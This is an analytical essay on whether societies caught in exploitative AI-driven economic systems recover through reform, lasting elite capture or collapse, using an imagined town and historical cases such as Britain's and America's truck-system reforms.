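# Whether societies recover from AI-driven dystopias through course correction or collapse

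## What correction, capture and collapse mean

An AI-driven dystopia is a society in which AI systems exploit the people who need them for income, credit, work or public services. Writers disagree about what would happen to such a society. Some expect course correction, meaning reform that ends or greatly reduces a harm while the state and the economy keep working. They often draw on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who called the protective political reaction to harmful markets a countermovement. Others expect elite capture, in which the people who own, run and profit from the systems (the elites) gain control of the public institutions meant to restrain them. Some of these writers think capture ends in collapse, a rapid and lasting loss of a society's central government, population or economic organisation, while others think the captured order lasts.

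Nobody has observed a whole society go through an AI-driven dystopia, so much of the evidence comes from older crises. One theory of those, structural-demographic theory, holds that falling popular living standards, too many aspirants to elite positions and weak state finances together produce political crises. CrisisDB, a database of historical societal crises and their consequences, makes it possible to count how crises ended, and its main published analysis covers 168 cases. But the counts are useful only if two people would classify the same country's outcome the same way.

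### How one town's system could turn predatory

In an imaginary town of 30,000 adults, one company sells the same AI service to the large employers, the banks and the town council. The employers use it to set wage offers and shifts, the banks to price loans, and the council to check claims for housing and disability benefits. In the first year almost everybody gains. Loan decisions take minutes, benefit payments arrive sooner, and shift managers can no longer keep the good hours for their friends.

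Each customer gives the software a target that looks reasonable. The employers want the smallest wage bill that keeps staff turnover below 20 percent a year. After enough varied offers, the software's records show that applicants with little in savings accept lower wages, so it offers them less. The banks want the highest return after defaults, and people with irregular hours turn out to accept more expensive loans because they have few other places to borrow. The council wants fewer wrong payments. It counts the money it had to recover but not the people it wrongly refused, so refusals rise, most of all among residents who seldom appeal. These effects reinforce each other. A lower wage leaves a household with less in savings, which leads to a more expensive loan, which reduces its savings further and lowers the next wage offer, and a refused benefit claim speeds up this cycle.

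Nobody planned this circle, and no component has malfunctioned. An auditor who checked a single loan file would find a defensible price. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues more generally that systems that are "helpful, harmless, and policy-compliant at the interaction level" can still harm institutions, and that the harm often emerges only in the aggregate.

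A predatory system is an arrangement that takes more from its users than it gives them, and that they cannot leave without serious loss. Both conditions are necessary, so a bad phone app that anyone can delete is not predatory, and neither is a fairly run water company, however badly people need water. Suppose a warehouse worker in the town ends up $1,500 a year worse off than under the old arrangements, after allowing for what the quicker loans and payments are worth to her. The old arrangements are only one possible baseline, and the company would surely prefer another. Leaving would cost her $12,000, because she would have to move, go some months without wages and build a new credit history. She would need eight years to earn that back, and she doesn't have the $12,000, so she stays. She is in a state of dependence, which means that a person would lose more by leaving a system than by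 staying in it.

Intent can develop later, once the company's managers see where the profit comes from and have a reason to defend it. They hire the council's former head of benefits, pay for a few election campaigns, and point out, correctly, that the council can no longer process claims without their software. If the council then stops enforcing its own rules against the company, the town has elite capture as well as a predatory system.

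### Leaving and complaining

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for the worker's position. People whom an organisation is failing can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and organise within it, which he called voice. Some people have neither option, and a Tufts University summary of Hirschman's book, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, treats that as a sign of oppression.

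Most people in the town cannot leave, so correction depends on voice. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder built a formal model in 2017 in which voice by itself achieves almost nothing. In the model, a government gives back what it took from a citizen only if keeping her is worth more to it than what it would give up, and if she would lose less by leaving than she stands to win back. The warehouse worker would lose far more by leaving than she could win back, so the council can ignore her.

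But the model leaves out the problem of getting people to organise, and a closed exit can help with that. The political scientist Luis Medina uses the example of a dictator who is considering raising the price of water fivefold. Nobody can stop drinking or find cheaper water, and the increase hits everyone at once, so each person has good reason to expect the others to protest too. Partial exit may even be worse than none. Hirschman noticed that officials in a failing school system can have a quieter life once the parents who complain most have moved their children elsewhere. Likewise, if the town's nurses and engineers can find jobs in the next county, the people best placed to run a campaign will leave.

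Like the water price, the town's service covers everybody, but it takes a different amount from each person, privately and a little at a time. No resident knows what wage the software offered the neighbours. An update that stopped 2,000 benefit payments in one month would probably prompt more voice than ten years of small losses.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give three reasons why people who do complain still struggle to contest automated decisions. Nobody can reliably check whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its output. An AI system can process millions of decisions, while appeals procedures developed around caseworkers who handled hundreds. And trade secrets or contracts can keep the records from courts and auditors. These obstacles are worse in combination, because better tools for reading models would help with the explanations but not with the volume of decisions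 or the withheld records.

Voice also needs leverage, which is the ability of ordinary people to harm the interests of elites through strikes, votes, boycotts, revolt or refusal to fight. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that governments answer to citizens in large part because they need citizens' taxes, labour, military service and consent, and have to offer concessions to get them. If software can replace much of that cooperation, citizens have less leverage. This is the worry behind gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces their participation.

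### Four outcomes

Suppose a whole country runs the way the town does. (The town itself is too small to collapse, because a higher level of government would probably step in and run it if its council went bankrupt.) Four outcomes are possible for the country. One is lasting capture, meaning elite capture that neither reform nor breakdown ends for generations.

| Outcome | What an observer would have to see | Over what period |
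|---|---|---|
| Lasting correction | Underpayment, overpriced loans and wrongful refusals fall by half or more. Taxes, courts and payments keep working. The reform survives a government that opposed it. | At least 25 years |
| Correction later undone | The same fall, then a return of most of the harm after repeal, cuts to enforcement, or a new system that escapes the rules. | Fall and return within 25 years |
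| Lasting capture | The harm continues and the state still works. The companies keep control of the regulator's appointments, budget or records through repeated attempts at reform. | At least two generations, about 50 years |
| Collapse | Central government, population or economic organisation shrinks drastically and does not recover. | The fall within about 25 years, the effects for more than 25 years after it |

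The 25 years come from *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* (Cumming and Peterson, 2017), which proposes four tests for collapse. The society must lose its identity, meaning that its key actors, parts and interactions disappear. The loss must be substantial and fast, typically taking under 25 years where people are concerned, and its consequences must last longer than a generation. The paper meant these tests only for collapse, so using a generation for reform as well is a convention. It is defensible because a rule that has lasted 25 years has usually outlasted the politicians who passed it and at least one government that disliked it. The threshold of a half is cruder, and an observer could choose another number as long as they did so before seeing the results.

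Applied strictly, the speed test excludes some famous cases. Detroit's population fell from about 2 million in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013, and the Lowland Maya population in Guatemala fell by over 90 percent between roughly AD 790 and 890. Cumming and Peterson mention both among events that people have labelled collapses, but both declines took longer than 25 years. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) defines collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", such as central control, specialised occupations and social ranks. He allows slightly longer for it, "a few decades", and classes anything slower or milder as weakness and decline. The lost order must also have existed, or been developing, for more than one or two generations, so he doesn't count the end of the Carolingian Empire as a collapse.

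So "correction or collapse" leaves out half of the table, as well as slow decline and foreign takeover, which aren't in the table. Tainter argues that collapse can happen only in a power vacuum. If there is a strong neighbour, it takes over the failing state, and ordinary people get a new ruler with much the same administration. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires shrank in this way over centuries without any sudden loss of complexity. Tainter suggests, as a lead for further research, that this explains why European peasants pressed for a share in decisions, because an equivalent state would have taken them over if their own had fallen apart. This is close to Hirschman's argument applied to a whole continent, since the peasants had no exit and could only use voice.

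The outcomes can follow one another. A reform may hold for fifteen years, then fail and give way to capture, which may last thirty years and end in breakdown. The outcomes are also hard to tell apart early on. Five years after a successful reform, nobody knows whether it will last or a later government will undo it. Chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, have been in wide use for less than a fifth of the time needed to conclude that a correction has lasted.

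### Collapse as a route to recovery

Some scholars see collapse as a way out. Tainter calls it an "economizing process" because when people pay more and more for an administration that gives them little extra in return, shedding it can leave many of them better off. *The rewards of ruin*, by the collapse researcher Luke Kemp, cites skeletal evidence that men around the Eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the Late Bronze Age empires fell. After the fall of Rome, people across continental Europe also grew taller, and their skeletons had fewer bone lesions and less tooth decay. Kemp mainly attributes these gains to the end of predatory rule. He argues that most past states were predatory and took grain as tax, so people ate more and better once the tax collectors had gone. He also points to Somalia, where almost every quality-of-life indicator improved after the state fell apart in 1991,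 and by more than in its stable neighbours.

Skeletons capture only part of how well people lived. Luke Kemp also acknowledges a survivor effect. When many people die or move away, those who remain can bargain for higher wages, as happened after the Black Death. Taller skeletons may therefore reflect population loss as well as the end of the state.

Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* defines it as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet its population's basic needs. This excludes most cases in which people were better off afterwards, because a society whose people could feed themselves better would not count as collapsed. Defining collapse as the loss of central government, population or economic organisation includes those cases. Under that definition, collapse and recovery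 can go together, but the result still isn't course correction, because the state did not keep working.

Ancient collapses are a poor guide to what collapse would do to a modern country. Tainter grants that losing the administration is a clear disaster for people who cannot produce their own food. Such people were a minority in the agrarian societies he studied but are nearly everyone in a modern country. Under what Luke Kemp calls the Somalia-Denmark rule, the more helpful a state is and the more its citizens rely on it, the worse the result if it collapses. Reliance on a predatory AI system would also make its collapse worse. The warehouse worker loses $1,500 a year to the service, but if it stopped tomorrow she might get no wages or benefits until somebody rebuilt the payroll.

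### How much people rely on AI now

By the usual counts, many people use AI but still rely on it fairly little. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that multiple accounts and devices can inflate the figure. In July 2026 the company said it had more than two million business customers, according to CTV News. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 percent of US employees say they use AI at least weekly. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives a higher figure from a national tracking survey with a looser question, in which 45.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent the previous November.

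In the same survey, workers used generative AI for only 6.3 percent of all work hours, and it saved them 2.2 percent of their total hours. If the tools vanished overnight, the direct loss would be about one working hour in 45. Gallup's findings also suggest a limited effect. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Andy Kemp, 2026), frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

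All of these figures cover people who use an AI tool themselves. The warehouse worker's dependence on the town's service would not appear in them, because the employers, the banks and the council use the service and she is only affected by the decisions. A country could depend heavily on AI in this way while its workers spent 6 percent of their hours using a chatbot.

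## The case that societies correct course

Like the warehouse worker in the imaginary town, most mill hands in early industrial Britain depended on machines that other people owned. Power looms determined their hours and pay. Their great-grandchildren earned far more, worked shorter days and could vote. People who expect societies to recover from exploitative AI usually have some version of this history in mind. They disagree about what caused the improvement, which matters because a cause that worked in 1870 may be missing now.

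### How markets provoke a reaction

Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, describes the nineteenth century as a double movement in which markets kept expanding and a countermovement kept checking them. A market that runs itself needs a price for everything that goes into production, including labour, land and money. But nobody produces human beings in order to sell their work, so treating labour as a commodity is a fiction. If the price of copper falls, its owner can store it until the price recovers, but a weaver whose wage falls below the cost of food cannot wait. Polanyi thought that a society that left people and land entirely to the market would destroy both.

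Britain's Parliament built such a market on purpose. In 1834 it abolished the allowances that had topped up low wages, so that unemployed workers had to choose between whatever wage they could get and the workhouse. In 1844 it tied the currency more tightly to gold, and in 1846 it opened the country to cheap foreign grain. Polanyi argues that the three measures depended on each other, because manufacturers could survive a gold-backed currency only if wages could fall, and wages could fall only if bread became cheaper. Carrying out these measures took a growing staff of officials.

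Polanyi argued that laissez-faire was planned but the reaction against it was not. In 1884 the philosopher Herbert Spencer listed recent laws that he thought betrayed liberal principles. Parliament had appointed food inspectors, banned coal mines with only one shaft, and tried to stop chimney sweeps from sending children up narrow flues. Most of the people who passed these laws believed in free markets and opposed socialism, and they were dealing with one danger at a time. Workers and landowners pushed hardest for protection, but businesses needed it too, and central banks partly protected them from sudden falls in prices.

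If Polanyi is right, a correction can begin without anyone turning against AI. A councillor in the imaginary town could want more of the software and still vote to require that a person review every refused benefit claim.

Protection also did damage. Tariffs reduced other countries' exports, and cartels and fixed wages made slumps last longer. Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currency for a fixed amount of gold, so protecting the unemployed with heavy spending risked a run on the currency. Polanyi lists the labour parties that had to leave office "to save the currency": in Austria in 1923, in Belgium and France in 1926, and in Germany and Britain in 1931. Workers' parties were strong in parliament and owners were strong in the factories, so each side could paralyse the other. People became frightened and accepted whoever offered an easy way out.

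Polanyi argues that the reaction to markets could take the form of fascism, which he describes as a reform of the market economy that eliminated every democratic institution. Fascism didn't need a mass following. Hitler had a vast movement behind him, but Mussolini had a small one and Spain's Primo de Rivera had none, and people already in high office let each of them into power.

A fascist government might well reduce unemployment or underpayment, so it could count as course correction under a narrow definition. But its reforms would fail the test of surviving a government that opposed them, because a dictatorship does not allow such a government to take office. It would also cause new harm far greater than the harm it reduced.

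In Polanyi's view, Britain and the United States avoided this outcome partly because they abandoned the gold standard in time, Britain in 1931 and the United States in 1933. After the American decision, bankers could no longer block reform by warning of a panic. The ability to leave mattered for governments as well as for individuals, since both countries were rich and central enough to leave a system that weaker countries could not leave without wrecking their trade.

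### Why wages eventually rose

*Power and Progress* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) examines a thousand years of new technology and finds that most people gained only when somebody forced the owners to share. Better ploughs, mills and crop rotation in medieval and early modern Europe brought almost nothing to peasants, who were close to 90 percent of the population. Britain's textile factories made fortunes for nearly a century before workers' incomes rose. The cotton gin raised the productivity of American plantations and also made slavery more brutal.

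On this account, Britain changed as countervailing powers grew, meaning groups strong enough to resist the owners. Workers formed unions, parties had to compete for their votes, and newspapers could expose abuses. These groups won higher pay and legal protection, and they also influenced which machines employers bought. A machine can help a worker produce more, or it can replace her or monitor her. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Johnson explains that American unions accepted the machines but insisted that employers train union members to run them, because demanding only higher wages would have given employers more reason to automate.

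Loungani, who reviewed Acemoglu and Johnson's book for the International Monetary Fund, points to the three decades after the Second World War, when labour's share of national income rose. The later record is worse. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were outside the labour market rose from about 6 percent in the 1960s to about 12 percent by the time the book was written.

Defenders of markets explain the same long rise in living standards differently. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, appeals to history as evidence that technology makes lives better. Adam Smith described the classic mechanism in the eighteenth century. Better machines let each worker produce more, the economy grows, and employers bid against each other for staff. People also learn new skills, and high profits attract competitors. *Does history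 say AI will kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the cycle from a technology's introduction, through its impact and correction, back to normal life is getting shorter. In the town, a rival bank might notice that people with irregular hours pay too much for loans and offer them cheaper ones without a new law.

Supporters of the market view also warn about reform, and Polanyi conceded part of their argument, that protection helped turn competitive markets into monopolies. If the council required every AI supplier to pass a $5 million audit, the company that already runs the town's systems could afford it, but a small competitor probably could not.

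Growth clearly contributed a lot. Unions could not have won a share of gains that didn't exist, and Acemoglu and Johnson themselves credit a wave of American innovation alongside unions, elections and labour law. Because these all arrived in overlapping decades, British history alone is not enough to separate their effects.

But the market view is especially weak for predatory systems, because competition protects people by giving them somewhere else to go, and users of these systems cannot easily leave. The rival bank helps borrowers only if it sets its own prices and can judge applicants without the company's records. A competing software supplier might not help at all, because its customers would be the banks, and it could win their business by extracting more money from borrowers. Correction can also come too late for the people first harmed. Somebody who started in a cotton mill in 1790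 had probably died before incomes rose, whichever explanation is correct.

### Crashes as turning points

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771: the first factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and computing. She argues that each goes through the same sequence. In the installation period, investors pour money into the new technology and build more than anyone can yet use at a profit. A few people become very rich while older industries and their workers suffer, and then the bubble bursts.

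In the crash, investors lose their money, but the railway tracks or cables stay in place for others to use cheaply. Financiers also lose their authority, so governments can pass banking rules and social protections they could not have passed during the boom. If governments do this, a deployment period follows, in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and far more people benefit. Mass production is the clearest example. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, the stock market crashed in 1929, and the New Deal and the post-war welfare states came before the broad prosperity of the 1950s and 1960s.

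In Perez's first four revolutions, the crash came 18 to 22 years after the starting event. Computing fits this pattern less well. Intel launched its first microprocessor in 1971, the dot-com bubble burst 29 years later, and a much larger crash followed in 2008. Perez treated the two crashes as one turning point, which is reasonable, but nobody could have read them that way in 2001. No golden age comparable to the post-war one has followed yet.

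It is also unclear where AI belongs in the sequence. Perez regards it as part of the computing revolution, which would mean the reforms that should open the deployment period are overdue. If AI is instead a sixth revolution that began with ChatGPT in 2022, the earlier intervals would put its crash in the early 2040s, and the warehouse worker would wait about twenty years longer for reforms. Five cases are too few to settle which reading is right.

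### Dismantling rule by machines

Harvard historian Jill Lepore published *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* in August 2026. In NPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she describes the artificial state as "government by machine instead of government by consent", in which corporations own public debate and take over many functions of nation-states. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she treats punch-card censuses and social security numbers as ordinary tools of modern government. She thinks the danger grew in this century, as technology executives came to see themselves as above the nation-state.

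According to The Living Library's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Lepore argues that people can dismantle the artificial state as they dismantled feudalism, fascism and slavery, once they have identified its parts and where they came from. She thinks most of it happened by accident. Pollsters, for instance, switched from knocking on doors to telephoning because it was more efficient, and nobody meant any harm. A long series of choices produced the artificial state, so people can make different ones.

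Jill Lepore sees the current backlash against AI, including the fights over data centres, as democracy working as it should. Park (2026), in *Dr. Jill Lepore*, reports her view that resistance from workers, artists, regulators and other citizens gives democratic institutions time to catch up with AI, including the systems that companies and governments use for hiring, credit, criminal sentencing and public services. This argument is stronger than it may look, because although delaying a council's new benefits system by two years fixes nothing by itself, it gives the council time to test the system before dismissing the staff who could run the old one.

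Lepore's historical precedents give less support to course correction. They show that systems of domination can end, but not that states and economies keep working while they do. Allied armies ended fascism in Germany and Italy by invading, the United States ended slavery through a civil war, and feudalism took centuries to disappear from Europe. Britain's abolition of slavery by statute in 1833 is a much better example of course correction. Her argument that the machine will run into natural limits has the same problem. She illustrates it with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, which describes collapse rather than correction. People live in cells where a machine supplies everything they need, and they die when it breaks down.

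Her remedy is for citizens with reliable news to meet face to face and deliberate. When NPR's interviewer asked for a plan, she joked that historians have only pencils. Szalai (2026), in *Rule by automation*, finds her picture of democratic life almost sentimental, and points to the citizen with a badly paid job rushing to vote before the polls close. That objection is serious for a theory of correction, because meetings demand the most from people with unpredictable shifts and little spare time, who are also the people the town's software exploits most.

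### From harm to enforcement

All of these accounts except the market view rely on much the same chain of events. People feel a harm, blame it on the right cause and organise against it. Part of the elite takes up their demand, a legislature turns it into law, and officials enforce the law. A correction can fail at any of these steps.

Harm was relatively easy to notice when a mine shaft collapsed or a child got stuck in a chimney. The town's small, private losses are much harder to notice, and residents might need a leaked document to learn that they share a problem.

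People could then blame the wrong thing. According to Polanyi, governments in the 1920s regularly blamed weak currencies on high wages and unbalanced budgets, and hardly anyone in Britain questioned the decision to return to gold at an unrealistic rate. The monetary system was hurting workers, and the official remedy was to cut their pay and benefits. Acemoglu and Johnson seem alert to this problem, since their remedies, as listed by The Irish Times (2023), begin with changing the story that people tell about technology, before building countervailing powers and writing policy. AI could complicate the first step. In Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, Lepore notes that voters now ask chatbots how to vote. Some will presumably also ask chatbots who is to blame for their pay.

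Factories used to make organising easier by bringing workers together. The radical John Thelwall, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, called every large workshop "a sort of political society, which no act of parliament can silence". The town's software keeps workers apart by giving each a separate schedule. Phones make up for some of this, since 500 people can compare their offers in an afternoon if one of them thinks to ask. But Lepore told NPR that social media has done its worst political damage in healthy democracies, where there was more to lose, so the tools that make contact easy may also make lasting organisations harder to build.

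Elite support depends on divisions within the elite, though fear of revolt can move a united elite too. In Britain, landowners could back limits on factories partly because they did not own them. The employers, banks and council in the town all profit from the same service, so the workers' possible allies are doctors, churches, shopkeepers whose customers are poorer, and perhaps a rival company. Allies who join for their own reasons may have quite different aims from the workers. Conservative politicians in interwar Europe, for example, often took up popular anger to weaken the labour movement.

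Passing the law may be hardest where the government itself depends on the system. Under the gold standard, Polanyi writes, governments had to take bankers' advice on money because only the bankers could know which policies would cause a panic. Léon Blum's government took office in France in 1936 on condition that it would not ban gold exports, and Polanyi thought this doomed its reforms from the start. The town council similarly has to ask the company it wants to regulate whether a new rule would stop the benefit payments. A working backup, even a slow and expensive one, would free the council from relying on the company's answer, as leaving gold freed the American government from relying on bankers' advice.

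Enforcement differs from the earlier steps because it has to succeed every year, while a law only has to pass once. Inspectors need staff, access to records and superiors who want them to find violations, long after the public has lost interest. A company that failed to stop the law can still lobby to cut the inspectors' budget.

A chain like this can support both optimism and pessimism. Suppose each of the six steps has an 80 percent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. A single attempt at reform then has only about a 26 percent chance of success (0.8^6). If societies try once per decade, the chance of at least one success in 50 years is about 78 percent. That figure assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder, which people who fear elite capture deny. If the company responds to the first attempt by taking control of the regulator, the later attempts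 all face the same obstacle, and the odds stay much closer to 26 percent.

### Prediction or hindsight

The theory of the double movement can fit nearly any outcome. Protective laws count as the countermovement, a fascist takeover counts as its dark form, and if nothing has happened yet, the reaction may still be coming. Polanyi noticed that his liberal opponents gave much the same account as he did, in which markets spread and protection followed. But they thought the protection was a mistake and that the market would have solved its own problems without it, and agreement about the events could not settle that dispute.

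When Polanyi did make definite predictions, he was often wrong. He expected his age to be credited with seeing the end of the self-regulating market. The blog emptywheel says this didn't happen and that the market's successor is now called neoliberalism. That is too strong, because public pensions, labour laws and central banks survived, but faith in self-regulating markets certainly returned. In a foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz describes how Russia's economy shrank by almost half during rapid market reforms, while poverty rose from 2 percent of the population to nearly 50 percent. Polanyi also saw no sign of a real comeback for Britain's two-party system, but it returned at the 1945 election, a year after his book appeared.

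Polanyi's own evidence suggests a narrower rule. Harm may provoke a reaction almost everywhere, but relief seems to depend on how much power the victims have. In colonies, he writes, outsiders forced markets on people who had no power to protect themselves, and the result was "unspeakable suffering". British workers got the vote only after the worst of the adjustment was over.

That is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's position, which is easier to test because an observer can measure union membership, electoral competition and press freedom before the outcome is known. South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s fit it poorly, since both governments suppressed independent unions and restricted elections while real wages rose quickly. One could reply that their rulers feared communist neighbours and needed a contented population, but then the list of countervailing powers has to include foreign threats,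 and the theory becomes harder to disprove. The two countries are also some of the best evidence for the market view, although their governments directed investment heavily.

None of these writers promises success. Acemoglu and Johnson think that taking control of technology away from a narrow elite may be harder now than it was in the nineteenth century. According to Harvard FAS, Lepore warns in her book that "nobody should trust historians to make predictions", though Szalai reads the same book as treating the artificial state's doom as inevitable.

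All of these accounts probably look stronger than they are because they draw mostly on Britain and the United States, which both reformed in the industrial era without a revolution or a dictatorship. Anyone who builds a theory mainly on those two countries will tend to find that harm leads to reform. Testing the theory would require a list of crises chosen without regard to how they ended.

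## How four societies reformed under pressure, and how long it took

In the nineteenth century, many coal and iron companies ran something close to the imaginary town's service. They paid their workers partly in goods, or in paper and tokens that only the company's store would accept at full value. People called this the truck system, from an old word for barter. British and American reformers spent generations trying to abolish it, so it is probably the best historical test of whether a predatory system can be reformed.

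### Wages that went back to the employer

Around 1871 a government commission investigated truck in Scotland. A miners' leader estimated that about 25,000 Scottish miners and ironworkers worked at places with a company store or a fee on early pay, and about 20,000 at places without a store. The commission's *General Description of the Truck System* explains how companies got workers to shop at their stores without paying them in goods. The companies paid wages only once a fortnight or once a month, and many families could not wait that long. A miner could draw part of his wages early, but he had to either pay a fee, commonly 2.5 to 5 percent, or spend most of the money at the store. On money drawn two weeks before pay day, the fee equals a yearly interest rate of 65 to 130 percent, though he had already earned much of that money.

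A man who drew an advance and then shopped elsewhere was called a "sloper". At the Carnbroe works, a clerk compared the cash office's slips with the store's books and listed the slopers. The storekeeper put a cross against the worst of them, and they got no more advances. He and the pit's overseer also discussed whom to dismiss when trade was slack. They picked men who did not usually take advances, so a miner who had saved enough to last until pay day was more likely to lose his job.

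Workers could struggle to get their wages in cash even when they owed the store nothing. In May 1870 a miner named William Dodds lost two sons within about a fortnight. His workmates promised just over a pound from their next wages towards the second burial, but the clerk offered him only 6 shillings of it in cash and the rest as credit at the store, even though Dodds had no debt there and had two weeks' pay waiting in the office. He paid for the burial with money he had set aside for his grocer.

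Married men suffered most, because they usually rented their houses from the employer and had families to move. They depended on the employer because quitting over the price of tea would mean losing their homes as well as their jobs.

The overcharging was hard to measure. A mines inspector told the commission that the stores usually set the prices that nearby shops followed, so comparing the two would miss much of the harm. Two local officials thought the stores were no more expensive than the shops around them, but the commission concluded that prices were habitually high. An auditor who checks one loan file in the imaginary town has the same difficulty, because the system has already affected whatever she compares it with.

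Competition between employers spread the abuse, although defenders of markets expect it to protect workers. When the Irish parliament considered repealing its truck laws, one speaker pointed out that paying in truck saved some employers so much that their rivals had to copy them or go out of business (Oireachtas, 1991). This competition also gave employers who paid in cash a selfish reason to support a ban.

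### A ban that nobody had to enforce

Between 1465 and 1820, Parliament passed 20 acts against truck (paying wages in goods), according to *The Truck System*, a Dartmouth Alumni Magazine review of a history of the subject. In 1831 it replaced them all with one. The new act made such payments void and let a worker sue for his full wages in cash, as if he had received nothing. An employer who broke the law risked paying twice, and supporters expected this threat to make the act enforce itself. In May 1870 The Spectator judged that their hopes had "proved delusive".

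The act left prosecution to the aggrieved worker, who had the most to lose. A miner who went to court had to pay a lawyer and could expect dismissal. One Scottish public prosecutor told the commission that for this reason he would not act even if a miner brought him a complaint, and that he could think of no other act of Parliament like it. Many people in Scotland also believed that an employer stayed within the law if he only threatened to stop a man's advances, the usual punishment. Campaigners founded societies to bring prosecutions, as the opening of *Workers, unions and payment in kind* describes, but truck outlasted them. In *Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent‐seeking state in Britain*, Tan (2011) finds that company paper was still an important part of the money supply in the third quarter of the century. In some areas it made up 38 percent of all wages.

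In 1886 the MP Charles Bradlaugh asked whether the government knew that Scottish mines and works habitually broke the law. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary answered that the chief inspector of factories knew of no such practice. Parliament amended the law a year later, and enforcement became part of the inspectors' job. Hansard records a later Home Secretary explaining in 1898 that inspectors had a duty to bring criminal charges when they learned of a clear breach in a mine.

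Even then enforcement was patchy. In 1889 Bradlaugh complained about an employer whom the district inspector had wanted to prosecute since the previous July (Hansard). The Home Secretary preferred to warn employers first. Employers could also pay in cash and take some of it back as fines for bad work, which the acts did not mention. Parliament dealt with fines in 1896, but the Home Secretary told MPs in 1897 that the new act gave him no means of enforcing it in shops (Hansard).

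The principle of payment in cash lasted until 1986, when Parliament repealed the Truck Acts over trade union objections so that employers could pay by cheque or bank transfer. Company stores did not return, although workers lost some protection against unfair deductions. Britain achieved a lasting correction, but for the first 56 years of the 1831 law, no one in government had to enforce it.

### How American company stores lost their customers

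In the United States, the courts also obstructed reform. Pennsylvania's legislature received its first petitions against company stores in 1843, according to *Contested Meanings of Freedom* (2013). A state survey published around 1880 found that company stores charged an average of one-sixth more than other stores. The state banned payment in store paper in 1881, but its supreme court struck down the law five years later in a case that a worker had brought over $87.67 in unpaid wages. The judges held that legislators could not dictate the terms on which competent adults sold their labour, and believed they were defending the worker's freedom.

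In 1899, Tennessee took a different approach and required companies to exchange their store orders for cash. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1901. According to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Knoxville Iron Company v. Harbison*, the company kept about 200 employees at least twenty days behind on their pay and offered them orders for coal in the meantime. A securities dealer bought 614 of these orders at 85 cents on the dollar and sued when the company would not redeem them. Unlike the Scottish miners, the dealer could sue because he expected a profit and had no job to lose. His profit came out of the workers' pay, but a law that outsiders have a financial reason to enforce may work better than one that relies on the victims.

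Companies kept looking for ways around such laws. In 1914 one was still arguing before the U.S. Supreme Court over orders payable "in merchandise only" (*Keokee Consolidated Coke Company v. W W Taylor*). Large firms in West Virginia turned their stores into separate corporations, which the state's rules on company stores did not cover. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Company scrip*, federal law banned wages in scrip (company money) in 1938, although some people say plantations in Alabama used it into the 1960s.

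Easier ways to avoid the company store probably did as much as the law to reduce the use of scrip. *Scrip* (Athey, 2024) attributes the decline in West Virginia partly to cars, mail-order shopping and wider access to credit. These let miners shop elsewhere. Scrip disappeared when the coal industry collapsed in the 1950s.

Some economists doubt that American company stores exploited people much. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, argues that competition from other stores and mines kept prices down, and that most miners were not in debt to the store. A mine with expensive groceries had to offer higher wages. *The Company Town* reports price comparisons that federal investigators made in 1922. In two districts of southern West Virginia, company stores charged about 5 and 9 percent more than shops in the nearest city, while in several other districts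 they charged the same or less. If wages made up the difference, some of these stores did not meet the first test of a predatory system, which is that it takes more than it gives.

Fishback's argument fits the American mines of the 1900s better than Scotland in 1871, where the commission saw no sign that districts with stores paid more than those without. Fishback says conditions depended on how badly employers needed workers. By 1922 an American miner could often move to another mine, while a Scottish miner with four children living in a company house usually couldn't.

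### Britain's slow wages and its factory inspectors

Truck belonged to a longer period in which British workers gained little from industry. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described it in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and the average real wage by only 12 percent. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about half. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

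Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, thinks this account is too pessimistic. He calculates that Allen's own method gives growth of 39 percent, not 46, and with newer data he finds that labour's share of income hardly changed. Cotton cloth prices fell faster than the cost of living, so mill owners could pay out a steady share of what they earned while their workers' wages bought little more than before. On Crafts's figures, capital gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Even so, output per worker grew about 1.6 times as much as workers' real earnings between 1770 and 1840.

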